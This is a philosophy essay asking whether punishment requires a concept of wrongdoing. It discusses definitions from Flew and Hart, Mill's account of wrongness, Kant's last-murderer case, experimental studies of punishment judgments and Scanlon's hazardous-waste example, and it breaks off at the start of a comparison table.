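# Whether punishment needs a concept of wrongdoing, and whether agents that care only about welfare could justify it

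## What punishment and wrongdoing mean, and three ways one might need the other

Punishment is a burden that a person or institution deliberately imposes on someone for a supposed offence. Philosophers mostly discuss prison sentences and criminal fines, but a school detention also counts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* explains that punishment needs justification because it treats people in ways that would normally be impermissible, such as locking them up or taking their money.

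The two main kinds of justification for punishment are consequentialist and retributivist. Consequentialists appeal to good effects, above all deterrence, the use of a threat to discourage people from offending. Retributivists appeal to desert, the idea that a person has a certain response coming to them because of what they did, whether or not that response does any good. Weaker retributivists use desert only to limit who may be punished and how much. A less familiar justification is that the person had a fair opportunity to avoid punishment, because they were well placed to escape it by choosing differently.

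People who give these answers usually assume that the person punished did something wrong. Whether they need to assume this is a separate question in moral philosophy. It becomes pressing when the punisher has no concept of wrongdoing and cares only about people's welfare or about keeping useful rules in force.

### The standard definition

Most discussions start from a list that Flew (1954), in *The Justification of Punishment*, drew up and that the Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart adopted with small changes. In a standard case of punishment:

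1. the treatment is unpleasant, or otherwise an evil, for the person who undergoes it;
2. it is for an offence, actual or supposed;
3. it falls on the offender, actual or supposed;
4. persons impose it, so it is no mere natural effect of the conduct;
5. the punisher acts on an authority that comes from the institution whose rules the offender broke.

Hart wrote of offences against legal rules. Flew wanted the list of elements to cover any system of rules, including a school's or a trade union's, and he allowed that the word "punishment" can still apply where one element is missing. The fourth element excludes gout, which is at most a natural penalty of drinking port. A free kick is a prescribed penalty for a foul. It is a sanction, meaning a burden that a person or body creates and attaches to the breach of a norm, but not every sanction is a punishment.

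Many philosophers add censure as a sixth element. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that condemnation distinguishes punishment from mere penalties such as parking tickets, and it also distinguishes punishment from a price. The working definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) includes censure.

Thomsen (2022), in *What is punishment?*, is less sure. He imagines a hostile AI that has taken over the world by 2092 and sends drones to give electric shocks to anyone who breaks its rules, with worse shocks for worse breaches. The AI has intentions but no moral sense, and everybody knows this, so the shocks express no disapproval. Anyone willing to call them punishments must treat censure as typical of punishment and no more than that. Another of his cases pulls the other way. A gang leader brands a recruit with a hot iron after the recruit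 has committed the serious crime that admission requires. The branding hurts, it comes from an authority and it responds to a wrong, yet it hardly seems to be a punishment, and the lack of censure would explain why. (So, Thomsen points out, might the fact that the recruit gains from joining.)

The offence is the element that matters for the question about wrongdoing. Thomsen restates it as a condition that punishment must respond to a wrongdoing, and tests it with an example of two sisters. A schoolmaster catches Pea, a habitual troublemaker, breaking school regulations, and gives her twenty strokes of the cane while scolding her for her moral failings. A year later Pea's sister Pod enters the school, and the schoolmaster, sensing the same wilful character, gives her the same twenty strokes and the same scolding. Pea's caning is a punishment, but Pod's seems to be something else, and the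 obvious explanation is that Pod has not done anything wrong yet.

The word "yet" causes trouble in the case Thomsen calls Pre-crime, where the authorities have excellent grounds to believe that a citizen will soon commit a serious offence. Besides preventing it, they imprison her for many years for the offence she would have committed. Thomsen finds nothing particularly odd in calling this punishment, so he loosens the condition to say that the punisher must be motivated by a supposed wrongdoing, past or future. Pod's case still doesn't meet it, presumably because the schoolmaster responds to a temperament, whereas the authorities have a particular act in mind. Others would reject the extension. Benn, in *An Approach to the Problems of Punishment* (1958), ruled out by definition any punishment that comes before the breach. Nayfeld, revising Hart's definition, makes punishment a response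 to "a past thing with which one is charged", so the person must be accused of something, but it need not be a wrong.

The example of the sisters supports a weaker claim than the word "wrongdoing" suggests. Pea broke school regulations. If the regulation had only fixed which staircase pupils take to lunch, caning her would be outrageous, but it would still be punishment. Ordinary usage seems to require an offence against some rule, but not obviously a moral wrong. According to Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, Hart himself avoided "wrongdoing" because it sounded too moralistic. Gardner complains that Hart's substitutes sound too legalistic, since spouses and friends often punish each other for things no law forbids. Anyone who accepts the censure condition will want more than a broken rule, because moral condemnation implies that there was something to condemn.

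### Why a definition cannot settle the matter

Even if correct usage of the word "punishment" did require a real moral wrong, nothing would follow about what anyone may do to anyone else. Benn's reply to critics of utilitarianism shows how tempting it is to think otherwise. Utilitarianism is the view that the right policy is the one that produces the most welfare overall, and critics had objected that it would approve of punishing innocent people whenever this deterred others. Benn replied that "punishment of the innocent" is logically impossible in the primary sense of the word. He argued that a utilitarian theory of punishment has to cover only punishment, not every technique that involves suffering.

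Hart called this sort of move a definitional stop. His objection, as Gardner sets it out, is that it evades the question. Even if punishment without guilt is logically impossible, one can still ask why anybody should keep the practice of punishment, when the alternative might be to detain and treat dangerous people whether or not they are guilty. Benn's own paper supports Hart's objection. Benn allowed that it need not be immoral to imprison members of a subversive party without charge, as Britain's wartime Defence Regulation 18B permitted. The definition gives such a prisoner no protection, because it only affects what other people call the imprisonment.

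Flew had already warned against "definitional jokers" that a debater pulls from a sleeve late in an argument. He compared justifying punishment from its concept alone to the Ontological Argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the concept of God. Thomsen adds that the choice of definition leaves every moral problem unchanged. Someone who includes wrongdoing in the definition still has to discuss acts that are just like punishment except that they respond to no wrong, and these are the same acts that someone who leaves it out has to discuss as punishments that are unjustified for that reason.

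### Moral wrongs, legal offences and broken rules

The word "wrongdoing" covers three kinds of conduct, and an act can be of one kind without being of the others. A moral wrong is conduct that violates what people owe to one another, such as betraying a confidence. A legal offence is conduct that the law forbids under threat of a sanction. A breach of a useful rule is a departure from an arrangement that works because nearly everyone keeps to it, such as the cleaning rota in a shared kitchen.

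Liars often do moral wrong, but, as Benn observes, nobody feels bound to punish them unless they lie on a tax return or in court. He also describes the reverse case, in which a man breaks an import regulation that he didn't know about but could have discovered. Benn thinks the man was imprudent but in no way immoral, yet he doesn't think the man could complain of wrongful punishment as an injured innocent. Benn leaves that verdict largely unexplained. One natural explanation is that the man had a decent chance to find out about the regulation and avoid the penalty, and that reason doesn't involve moral wrong.

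The senses often coincide, which makes them easy to confuse. Driving on the wrong side of the road breaks a useful rule and a law, and it also wrongs other drivers once they rely on the rule. The idealist philosopher F.H. Bradley insisted that a wrong must merit the punishment. J.D. Mabbott, who called his own theory retributive in 1939, required only that the person had broken a law. The careless importer meets Mabbott's condition but, on Benn's view of him, not Bradley's, although the two positions sound alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leans towards the richer notion for crime, because the criminal law presents its demands as more than a gunman's "or else". The law does present itself that way, but a follower of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, could reply that the presentation is one more technique of control.

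### By definition, for its justification, or in order to work

"Punishment needs wrongdoing" is also ambiguous. It could mean that punishment requires wrongdoing by definition. That claim is doubtful when "wrongdoing" means moral wrongdoing, and it would decide nothing even if it were true.

As a claim about justification, "punishment needs wrongdoing" means that a punishment is permissible only if the person punished has done wrong. On the strong version of retributivism that Gardner describes, the suffering of the guilty, in proportion to their guilt, is good in itself, and its relation to a past wrong makes it good rather than bad. Hart thought this view immoral. He held that the suffering of a punished person is always bad and that only a reduction in future offences can justify it. But he did not think that aim alone should decide who is punished, because reserving punishment for the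 guilty has a separate value that can compete with preventing crime. So a person can reject desert as the purpose of punishment and still require an offence. Whether the offence must also be a moral wrong is a further question.

Another claim is that punishment would fail at its job unless people saw the conduct as wrong. Whether that is true depends on what the punishment is for. If the aim is deterrence, Benn points out, it is mainly the threat that deters, and each actual punishment is to that extent an admission of failure. A threat can succeed if people know which act triggers the sanction, dislike the sanction and expect it to arrive. (The evidence that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews suggests that the certainty of getting caught deters more than severity does.) People don't have to think the act is wrong for the threat to work, as with parking tickets.

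In principle, moral reform requires a concept of wrongdoing, unlike deterrence. Benn distinguishes the offender who is merely deterred, having decided that crime isn't worth the punishment, from the one who feels remorse and resolves to stop because the acts were wrong. A punisher with no concept of wrongdoing could not aim at the second result. How far deterrence in real societies depends on a shared sense of right and wrong is an empirical question.

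### Two agents without the concept

One way to find out what the idea of wrongdoing contributes is to imagine agents who lack it.

A welfare-only agent ranks actions and policies solely by how well off they leave everyone. Suppose parked cars keep blocking the gate of a fire station. A welfare-only council will fine the drivers if fines keep the gate clear with the least total loss of welfare, including the drivers'. If a bollard would keep it clear just as well and burden people less, the council will install one instead. Bentham shared this outlook, holding that all punishment is in itself an evil and is acceptable only so far as it is expected to prevent a greater one.

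A coordination-rule agent follows and enforces rules because it is useful for people generally to follow them, and has no further idea that breaking them is wrong. For example, a warden on a crowded station staircase, where people walk up on the left and down on the right, sends back anyone who climbs on the right. If the management swapped the sides, the warden would enforce the new rule just as readily.

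The warden and a welfare-only agent act differently when a single passenger climbs the wrong side of an empty staircase at midnight. The warden sends her back because that is the rule. The welfare-only agent lets her climb, unless doing so would weaken the rule enough to matter for tomorrow's crowd. Like the warden, Thomsen's AI with its drones doesn't regard a breach as wrong, though a hostile AI's rules need not be useful to the people under them.

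Either agent could threaten, deter and impose graded sanctions. It seems that neither could be a retributivist, because neither thinks anyone has wronged anyone. But there is an old attempt to construct the idea of wrongness from elements that a welfare-only agent might already have.

### Mill's reversal

In chapter 5 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill explained wrongness in terms of punishment, reversing the usual order of thought, in which punishment may follow because the act was wrong. He wrote that people do not call an act wrong unless they mean to imply that the agent "ought to be punished in some way or other for doing it", whether by the law, by public opinion or, failing both, by the person's own conscience. In his view, a duty is something that others may exact from a person, as they exact a debt. They may have good reasons not to exact it, but the person could not complain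 if they did.

This is how Mill distinguishes morality from expediency. People may want others to act in a certain way, and may even despise them for not doing so, without thinking that the omission calls for punishment. They do not call such an omission wrong. Mill's sense of "punishment" is far wider than Flew's or Hart's because it includes pangs of conscience, which involve no second person or institution.

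A problem arises when someone uses wrongness, in Mill's sense, to justify punishment. Suppose Ann reads a friend's private letters aloud at a party, and somebody asks why she ought to be punished for it.

- Ann ought to suffer some punishment because her act was wrong.
- Her act was wrong, on Mill's analysis, only if she ought to suffer some punishment for it.

To show that she did wrong, one must already have shown that she ought to be punished, which was the question. Appealing to desert does not avoid this circularity. Mill reports the common view that a person deserves evil for doing wrong, so desert depends on wrongness, and wrongness depends on the same "ought" that desert was supposed to support.

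The breadth of "in some way or other" makes the reasoning slightly less circular. One could argue that the act was wrong because Ann ought to feel ashamed, and that her host may therefore refuse to invite her again. Shame and exclusion are different, so the conclusion doesn't simply repeat the premise. But the argument needs an extra premise to get from shame to exclusion, and the claim that she ought to feel ashamed still needs justification.

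Mill grounds both rights and punishment in welfare. If an objector asks why society ought to defend a person's rights, he writes, he can give "no other reason than general utility". He thinks the desire to punish grows out of self-defence and sympathy, and has nothing moral in it until it is subordinate to the general good. On this reading, Ann ought to face some sanction for reading out private letters, if only cold looks and a bad conscience, because such a sanction would leave people better off than none. Her act is wrong because she ought to face that sanction. The account is not circular, since the welfare reasons for the sanction do not assume that her act is wrong. But because wrongness is a conclusion drawn from those reasons, a utilitarian can call Ann's act wrong and mean it without adding any further reason to punish her.

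A utilitarian who wants the offence itself to count as a reason can justify the penal rule and the individual sentence separately, as Benn did, and as John Rawls did in 1955. Utility justifies having the rule, and the judge who applies it looks to whether the defendant broke it. The breach then helps to justify the particular sentence. This is not circular, because whether someone broke a rule depends on what they did and what the rule forbids. But the argument requires only the breach of a useful rule, and the warden on the staircase could offer the same reason. It is also less secure than it looks. Flew observed that someone can accept a system of rules for its usefulness and still propose an occasional exception, and that exceptional cases are not marked as exceptional when they come up.

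One can also reject Mill's analysis and say that an act is wrong because of the harm it does, without mentioning punishment. Gardner notes that a retributivist can accept this view of wrongness and also hold that the wrongdoer's suffering is good in itself. The two views are coherent together, but an agent that cares only about welfare cannot hold both, because it must count the offender's suffering as a loss, however guilty the offender is.

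## Kant's last murderer: punishment that benefits no one

Immanuel Kant described a hard case for an agent that cares only about welfare in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). The people of an island agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, but one murderer is still in their prison. Kant held that they must execute him before they leave, "so that each has done to him what his deeds deserve", and so that bloodguilt does not cling to them. If they leave him alive, Kant argued, others can regard them as accomplices in a public violation of justice.

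Duindam, in *How can punishment be justified?*, discusses the island example alongside Kant's general rule that a court may punish someone only because he has committed a crime, and never merely as a means to some other good, whether his own or society's. The judge must find him punishable before considering whether the punishment would be useful. Kant also rejected sparing a condemned prisoner who agrees to dangerous medical experiments and survives them. Physicians would learn something, but Kant thought that justice stops being justice if it can be traded for some other good. Duindam points out that Kant believed in a duty to forgive and forbade anyone to punish out of hatred, so his view is not a defence of revenge.

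Kant's appeal to bloodguilt embarrasses many of his admirers. Thomason notes in *The Symbol of Justice* that it is strange for Kant to worry about one missed execution when he also holds that people who choose to live without a state do wrong in the highest degree. She finds three more passages where he mentions bloodguilt and concludes that he meant it as a symbol of how people experience the demand that wickedness be met with harm. If bloodguilt were real, the execution would benefit the islanders by sparing them from it, and they would be killing a man for their own sake. On Thomason's reading, the execution has no such benefit.

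### Taking every benefit away

An ordinary prison sentence may deter other people, restrain the prisoner and comfort the victim, and someone may approve of it for any of these reasons. Kant's society is about to dissolve, so executing its last murderer can't reduce future crime. If the execution still seems necessary, the reason must be that the murderer deserves it. Philosophers call this positive desert, the claim that deserved suffering is itself a reason to punish.

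Hanging the murderer in Kant's example could still do some good. The islanders are about to disperse, and a freed murderer would leave with them, so hanging him might save a life somewhere else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Punishment* describes a test by the philosopher Gertrude Ezorsky that rules out such benefits. She imagined a world where punishment deters and reforms nobody, incapacitation is impossible and victims get no satisfaction from punishment. She thought it very odd to say that people there would still have a duty to punish. Kant would not have found it odd, since he wrote that human life has no value once justice perishes.

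Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, based his version on a real case, in which Timothy Chaney raped and robbed a woman in Anchorage, Alaska. *Does suffering suffice?* (Bauer and Poama, 2020) quotes it at length. Moore imagines that, before sentencing, an accident dulls Chaney's sexual and aggressive desires so much that he is no longer a danger to women, and that he inherits enough money never to need to rob again. He also imagines that the state could pretend to punish Chaney without anyone finding out. Moore expects most people to say that the state should still punish Chaney.

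Chaney and the murderer did something terribly wrong, but they also broke a law and a rule that everybody needs. A different offence helps to separate the wrong from the rule-breaking. Suppose the last prisoner on the island is serving a week for watering his garden on a Tuesday, when the water rota gives Tuesdays to the other side of the village. The rota was useful and he knew about it. Hardly anyone would insist that he finish the week when the boats are leaving in the morning. Perhaps there is still a faint reason to hold him, and people would overlook it only because his offence is so small. The arguments for executing the murderer have different implications for the gardener.

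### Why the islanders might owe the execution

Moore starts from people's judgments about particular crimes and looks for the principle that best explains them, rather than deriving desert from a higher principle. To show that these judgments are more than resentment, he asks readers to imagine that they committed the crime themselves. In one of his cases, a man killed his girlfriend because she had slipped out of his embrace in her sleep. Moore thinks that anyone who had done this would rightly feel "guilty unto death" and could not imagine a punishment too harsh to be fair. He takes this guilt to include the belief that one must suffer, and he treats the fact that people would hold this belief as good evidence that it is true.

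In this argument, the guilt is about having done wrong. Moore's main examples are crimes that would be wrong even if no law forbade them, and the argument would not work if they were replaced with breaches of a merely useful rule. If a man felt guilty unto death for breaking a rule about garden hoses, he would need reassurance, and his guilt would not be evidence that he should suffer.

The weak step is from guilt to deserved pain. Bauer and Poama cite the philosopher Victor Tadros, who doubts that a person who recognises her wrong feels guilty because she thinks she deserves to suffer. More likely, she suffers because she sees that she did wrong. If so, her guilt is evidence of the wrong but little evidence that anyone should add to her pain. Matravers (2011), in *Is Twenty-first Century Punishment Post-desert?*, finds the whole account implausible because it requires a demanding belief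 in moral facts and a good deal of trust in intuition as a guide to them. Moore also gives readers who don't share his reaction to Chaney no reason to adopt it.

Herbert Morris had offered a reason of that kind in 1968. In a just society, everyone benefits from other people's restraint and bears the burden of restraining themselves. An offender takes the benefit without bearing the burden, which gives him an advantage over those who kept the rules, and punishment removes that advantage. *Retributive Desert as Fair Play* defends this theory as the best explanation of intuitions about desert, and treats "paying back a debt" as an apt description of what an offender does.

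On Morris's theory, the wrong is unfairness to the people who obeyed. A useful rule is nearly enough for this argument, because the gardener broke the rota and kept his lawn green while his neighbours followed it and let theirs go brown. But Morris also needs the premise that it is unfair to exploit other people's restraint. A coordination-rule agent lacks that premise and knows only that the gardener broke the rota and that doing so makes the rota less reliable.

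The theory fits the gardener better than it fits the murderer. Matravers reports the usual objection, in the words of the criminologist Michael Tonry, that gaining an unfair advantage is not a plausible account of what makes many offences wrong. The murderer wronged the person he killed, and it would be bizarre to complain that he also gained an unfair advantage over the islanders who wanted to kill somebody and held back. Matravers adds that Morris's theory does not yield desert in the traditional sense. The offender deserved no particular amount of suffering before the society's scheme existed. He should lose whatever that scheme requires to restore the balance, and on Kant's island the scheme is about to end.

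A third defence is that punishing the murderer respects him as someone who chose to kill. The German philosopher G.W.F. Hegel wrote that punishment honours the criminal as a rational being. On this view, treating him as a patient, or ignoring what he did as one would ignore a fallen roof tile, denies that the act was his. Hart accepted part of this, although he rejected retribution as the aim of punishment. Matravers quotes Hart's demand that the state treat an offender as a person and not as something "alterable, predictable, curable or manipulable".

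Respect for choice can mean holding people to consequences they knowingly risked, as a casino holds a gambler to a lost bet. This version doesn't need wrongdoing, and it covers the gardener. But it shows at most that the prisoner can't complain about his sentence, which is no reason to carry it out when doing so would benefit no one. Waiving the sentence need not insult him, just as a casino can cancel a gambler's debt without insulting the gambler.

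Respect could also mean taking seriously that the murderer chose to do wrong. This would give the islanders a reason to respond to him even on their last day. That reason depends on his having done wrong, so merely breaking a rule, such as a water rota, would not supply it. But it is still unclear why they would have to kill him, since they could respond by telling him to his face what he did.

### Deserving blame without deserving pain

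In "Justice and Personal Desert", Feinberg argued that the basic things people deserve are attitudes, such as admiration, gratitude or resentment. They deserve treatment "only in a derivative way", so far as it is the natural or conventional means of expressing those attitudes. A runner deserves a medal because it expresses the admiration he deserves. Likewise, the murderer deserves condemnation, and he deserves hanging only if that is how his community expresses it. Feinberg elsewhere imagined a solemn public ritual, with music and drama, that would condemn a criminal without further hard treatment. With such a ritual, the islanders could give the murderer the condemnation he deserves without executing him.

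The American philosopher T.M. Scanlon defined desert more strictly in "Giving Desert Its Due" (2013). Desert justifies a treatment only if what the person is like and has done is enough to justify it. The justification can't also depend on the treatment's good effects, on an institution that calls for it, or on the fact that the person could have avoided it by choosing appropriately. To blame someone, on Scanlon's account, is to change one's attitude towards them, for instance by withdrawing trust, because of what their conduct shows about how they regard others. He thinks blame meets his test, since nobody has an unconditional claim to other people's trust. But he denies that wrongdoers deserve to lose their liberty or to suffer. A state that imprisons a murderer therefore needs some further justification, such as protecting other people, and the islanders have none.

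Derek Parfit went further in *On What Matters* (2011). He accepted that people can deserve gratitude, praise and moral criticism, but denied that anyone could deserve to suffer. Part of his case rests on doubts about free will. He also compared remorse with grief. People can want someone to grieve for a person he loved without wanting the pain for its own sake. In the same way, they can want a wrongdoer to understand what he did, even though understanding it will hurt.

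Defenders of desert can reply that blame is supposed to hurt. McKenna argues that the harm in blaming someone can be good, and not only as a means to something else. But he limits the argument to blame, and execution is far harsher than the contempt of one's neighbours. Antony Duff, whose theory Matravers discusses, tries to connect blame with punishment. Duff holds that words are sometimes too weak to express remorse, and that an offender may need to undergo some hardship to show his community that he is serious and be reconciled with it. Matravers is unconvinced, and thinks that censure may be deserved but that hard treatment needs a separate justification. Even if Duff is right about other cases, an executed man can't rejoin his community, and the islanders' community is breaking up anyway.

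In *Desert and Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Kelly (2012) rejects positive desert but keeps wrongdoing as a necessary condition of just punishment. She denies that the nature of the wrong shows how much an offender deserves to suffer. In her view, the right penalty depends partly on how common a type of crime is and how urgently society needs to prevent it. The murderer meets her condition, but the islanders have no such social reason to execute him.

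### What moves people to punish

Moore treats widely shared judgments as evidence, so it matters which judgments people share. In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) gave Princeton students short descriptions of crimes and asked how severe the punishment should be. They varied details that matter to desert, such as the harm done and the offender's motive, and details that matter to deterrence, such as how hard the crime is to detect and how much publicity the sentence gets. A crime that is hard to detect needs a heavier penalty to keep the threat effective, and a widely publicized sentence can deter more people.

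In the first study, with 336 students, the average sentence rose from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point severity scale when the offender deserved more punishment. The deterrence details had no detectable effect. The second study, with 329 students, combined several details to make the contrasts stronger. Severity rose from 2.9 to 5.0 when the offender deserved more punishment, and the deterrence details again had no detectable effect. Ninety-six of these students then sentenced the offender twice more. When told to give him what he deserved, they stayed close to their original answers (3.7 against 3.8). When told to deter, they raised the punishment to 4.8, whatever the circumstances of the crime.

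Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. In several versions, the less deserving offender was an embezzler and the more deserving one had illegally dumped toxic waste. Carlsmith and colleagues say that the seriousness of an offence has no place in a utilitarian calculation. But Bentham held that the more harm an offence does, the more punishment may be worth inflicting to prevent it, so a follower of Bentham might also punish the dumper more.

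A cleaner comparison changed only the motive for the crime. The embezzler either sent the money to his company's underpaid factory workers overseas or spent it on a lavish life and gambling debts. Severity was 3.7 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, a smaller difference but one that is hard to explain by the harm done. A third study, with 351 students, also held the crime constant, and sentences again varied with the motive but not with the chance of detection. The same law was broken in each case, so the students were apparently responding to how wrong the act was. The gambler's harsher sentence probably did not reflect an expectation that he would steal again, because the experiments in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000) varied the likelihood of further offences directly, and it made no difference to sentences.

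People's accounts of their motives are less consistent. The students in the third study wanted to spend more on preventing future embezzlement than on catching the culprit (5.5 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale). When asked directly about the two philosophies, they endorsed both, desert slightly more strongly. Carlsmith (2008), in *On Justifying Punishment*, found a related mismatch in nationally representative samples. People supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected the consequences of those laws.

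The experiments closest to Kant's island concern prison years that nobody will live to serve. In *Punishment after Life*, Aharoni, Nahmias and colleagues (2024) asked 182 American adults to vote on whether judges should be able to impose consecutive life sentences. 73% voted to allow this, although the instructions made clear that the offenders would never be eligible for parole under either policy. In another experiment, some students had to choose a release date between a 50-year-old offender's 110th and 150th birthdays. On average, they chose a date well after the earliest one allowed. When they learned of mitigating facts, such as brain damage, they took off 5.9 posthumous years in total, while students setting years he could live to serve took off 6.8.

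Bauer and Poama tested Moore's view more directly, and their results were less favourable to it. Their 881 online respondents read about a rapist who was sentenced to ten years, although he was no longer dangerous and his sentence would not deter others like him. The researchers varied how happy he was in prison, and whether he made amends by writing apologies to the victim and asking to work for an organisation that helps abused women. Respondents then rated from 0 to 10 how far justice had been done. Ratings were about 0.6 points higher when he was very unhappy than when he was very happy, and about 1.2 points higher when he made amends than when he did not.

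Asked an open question about the most important aim of punishment, only 12% of respondents mentioned suffering, while 35% mentioned deterrence. But 70% leaned towards agreement when asked whether criminals deserve to suffer even if it does no good. Bauer and Poama conclude that the support for Moore is mixed at best. Their experiment also doesn't answer Moore's central question, because the rapist went to prison in every version.

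Deterrence seems to influence some punishment, so desert is probably not the only motive. The review *Punishment: one tool, many uses* describes evidence that people are more willing to pay to punish a cheat who harmed someone else if they think he would harm them too.

Even if everyone on earth wanted the last murderer dead, that would show only what people want. It would support desert if such reactions were a reliable guide to moral truth, and there is some reason to doubt that they are. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured punishing too much over punishing too little, because letting a violent person go could be disastrous. People would then feel the urge to punish whether or not anyone deserved to suffer. Bauer and Poama note that Parfit made a similar suggestion about the belief that suffering can be valuable in itself. But this kind of argument might also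 cast doubt on the belief that pain is bad, since evolution presumably helps to explain that belief too.

The experiments can give a welfare-only agent a practical reason to punish as if it cared about desert. In *Putting Desert in Its Place*, Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein describe Paul Robinson's theory of "empirical desert", which holds that people are more likely to obey a legal system they find morally credible, so sentences that follow popular ideas of desert are an efficient way to prevent crime. This reason depends on the state continuing to exist, so it doesn't apply to the islanders, whose state is about to dissolve.

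### What a welfare-only agent would do on the island

A coordination-rule agent might carry out the execution, but not for Kant's reason. It can hang the man because the rule that murderers hang is in force, and it can keep the gardener locked up because that is also the rule. If the islanders repealed both rules on their last evening, the agent would release both prisoners. Kant would object to repealing the rule about murderers.

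A welfare-only agent must spare the murderer, because his death would harm him and, by stipulation, benefit no one else. The agent would also accept the medical bargain that Kant scorned if the expected benefits were large enough. It could look for an overlooked benefit of the execution, such as relief for the victim's mother, who might never sleep soundly while the murderer is alive. Her distress counts, but a faked hanging that fooled her completely would relieve it just as well and do less harm.

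Many people who are not Kantians will dislike that answer. The agent can reply that their intuitions come from a world in which murderers are dangerous and punishment often does some good, so they may be misleading about a case where neither is true. This reply is reasonable, but it commits the agent to saying that nothing has been left undone when the murderer goes free.

Another possible reply is that an agent concerned with good outcomes can value people getting what they deserve. Thomas Hurka develops this view in *Desert Holistic and Individualistic* (2014). On this view, there is an optimal amount of pain for each vicious person, and it is good that he suffers it. If one person is twice as vicious as another, giving him his optimal amount has twice the value, so it would be better to inflict deserved pain on Hitler than on someone slightly vicious. Hurka also finds it more plausible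 that leaving the vicious entirely unpunished is positively bad than that it is neutral. An agent with these values could order the execution because it produces the better outcome.

That agent is still a consequentialist, but it no longer cares only about welfare. Suppose that either the murderer or his blameless neighbour will spend a year in misery while the other spends it in comfort, and that the misery and the comfort would feel the same to either man. The amounts of welfare are the same either way, so a welfare-only agent is indifferent. Hurka's agent prefers that the murderer be the miserable one, and to form that preference it must know who has been vicious.

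Someone might claim that an agent that cares only about welfare could punish the murderer for his own good. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that a wrongdoer is better off punished than unpunished, because punishment cures his soul. But a murderer who is about to be executed has little time to benefit from the cure. And if suffering makes his life go better simply because he is guilty, the agent must decide whether he did wrong before it can work out how well off he is.

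## The hazardous waste site: how a fair chance to avoid harm can justify it

On Kant's island, the only reason left for hanging the murderer was that he deserved it. In *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon (1986) tried to justify punishment without assuming that anyone deserves to suffer. He built on Hart's earlier suggestion that people have reason to want how the law treats them to depend on their own choices. His main example is about a hazardous waste site rather than crime.

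A town has to move hazardous waste from an illegal dump near people's homes. If the officials leave the waste there, it will eventually seep into the water supply, but digging it up will release chemicals into the air. The officials choose a remote new site, build high fences around both sites and put up warning signs. They wet the waste down, carry it in covered trucks at quiet times and tell everyone to stay indoors. Enough chemicals still escape to damage the lungs of unusually sensitive people who breathe them in. Scanlon considers four people who do so:

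- A man never hears about the danger, despite newspaper stories, mailings, broadcasts and sound trucks, and goes for his usual walk.
- A woman hears the warnings but wants to watch the work, so she sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence.
- Another woman thinks it over and decides that, at her age, a perfect day for her outdoor project is worth the risk.
- A man hears the warnings and forgets them. He is exercising in his yard, breathing hard, when the trucks go by.

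Scanlon stipulates that the officials did everything anyone could reasonably expect, so in one sense none of the four can complain. But the reason seems to differ from case to case. The officials have an excuse for failing to reach the walker, because reaching him would have been far too expensive. The climber seems to have only herself to blame, regardless of how much the officials spent.

### Why people want a choice

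Scanlon starts with the reasons people have for wanting an outcome to depend on how they respond to alternatives. He calls one of these reasons the predictive value of choice. For example, a diner wants to order her own meal because her order is usually a good guide to what she will enjoy. This value depends on the conditions, since a friend might order better for her if she is drunk or doesn't know the cuisine.

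Choice has demonstrative value when the result shows something about the chooser. A husband may want to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would pick something she liked better, because his choice shows his feelings and his attention to her. Choice also has symbolic value when adults normally make a decision for themselves, because taking it away from one of them suggests that he is incompetent. The diner may prefer ordering badly to letting her friends see that she can't understand the menu.

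Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that an act is right if it accords with principles that nobody could reasonably reject, gives these personal reasons moral force. People could reasonably reject an institution that makes them bear the results of choices they made under terrible conditions, if others could have improved those conditions with little sacrifice. Once the conditions are good enough, other people have "done enough", and the person who chose has no complaint about what happens.

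Nobody wants the opportunity to inhale toxic dust, so choice has only predictive value in the waste case. A warning, like a fence, is useful because it makes exposure less likely. A council that cared only about welfare could also favor warnings, since they are cheap and prevent harm. But Scanlon denies that the demand to let outcomes depend on people's choices is part of a general duty to promote their welfare, and he thinks the two can conflict. On his view, each resident has a claim to reasonable protection, whereas the council would drop the warnings whenever the same money would prevent slightly more harm elsewhere.

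### Whether the climber gave up her right to complain

Many people would say instead that the climber gave up her right to complain because she knew the danger and went anyway. Scanlon calls this the Forfeiture View. It isn't a claim about desert, because it applies equally to the woman with the outdoor project, whose decision was neither foolish nor immoral.

Scanlon thinks the value of choice already explains what is right in this view. The officials gave the climber the control over her safety that everyone would want, although it turned out to be worth less to her than to most people. They didn't manage to give the walker that control. The forgetful man never decided to take a risk, yet if the officials did enough to warn him, he has no more complaint than the climber. This suggests that what matters is having the choice, whether or not one consciously makes it.

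Scanlon also thinks the Forfeiture View gives too little weight to the conditions in which people choose. A choice can be fully voluntary even when others should have done more for the chooser than put him in that position. People also know that they sometimes choose badly, even when they can see which option is worse, so they can reasonably want some protection from their own mistakes. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon added the example of a long-term contract that a fourteen-year-old signs without adult guidance. The contract should not be binding because fourteen-year-olds are so likely to choose unwisely, even though many are able to choose wisely.

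Voorhoeve, in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, finds these arguments weaker than they look. He takes the Forfeiture View to be that an informed choice is enough to remove a complaint, which allows that carelessness might remove it too. The forgetful man is then not a counterexample, though he is one if the view is that people must bear a burden "if and only if" they actively chose it, as Olsaretti (2013) puts it in *Scanlon on Responsibility and the Value of Choice*. A defender of the view can also reply that fourteen-year-olds typically lack the experience and self-control that a binding choice requires.

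Voorhoeve rejects the Forfeiture View anyway, because of a variation on the waste case. Suppose the town could cover the waste, so that anyone exposed would only cough for a week. The climber would stay at home, since there would be nothing to see. But the cover would use up some of the money for warnings, so the walker would not be warned and would get the cough. Without the cover, the walker would be warned, but the climber would get incurable emphysema. On the Forfeiture View, the walker could complain about his cough, but the climber could not complain about her emphysema. The view therefore implies that the town should leave the waste uncovered, which is very hard to accept.

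### From the fence to the prison

Scanlon compares the waste policy with criminal punishment element by element.

| | Moving the waste | Punishing crime |
|---|---|---|
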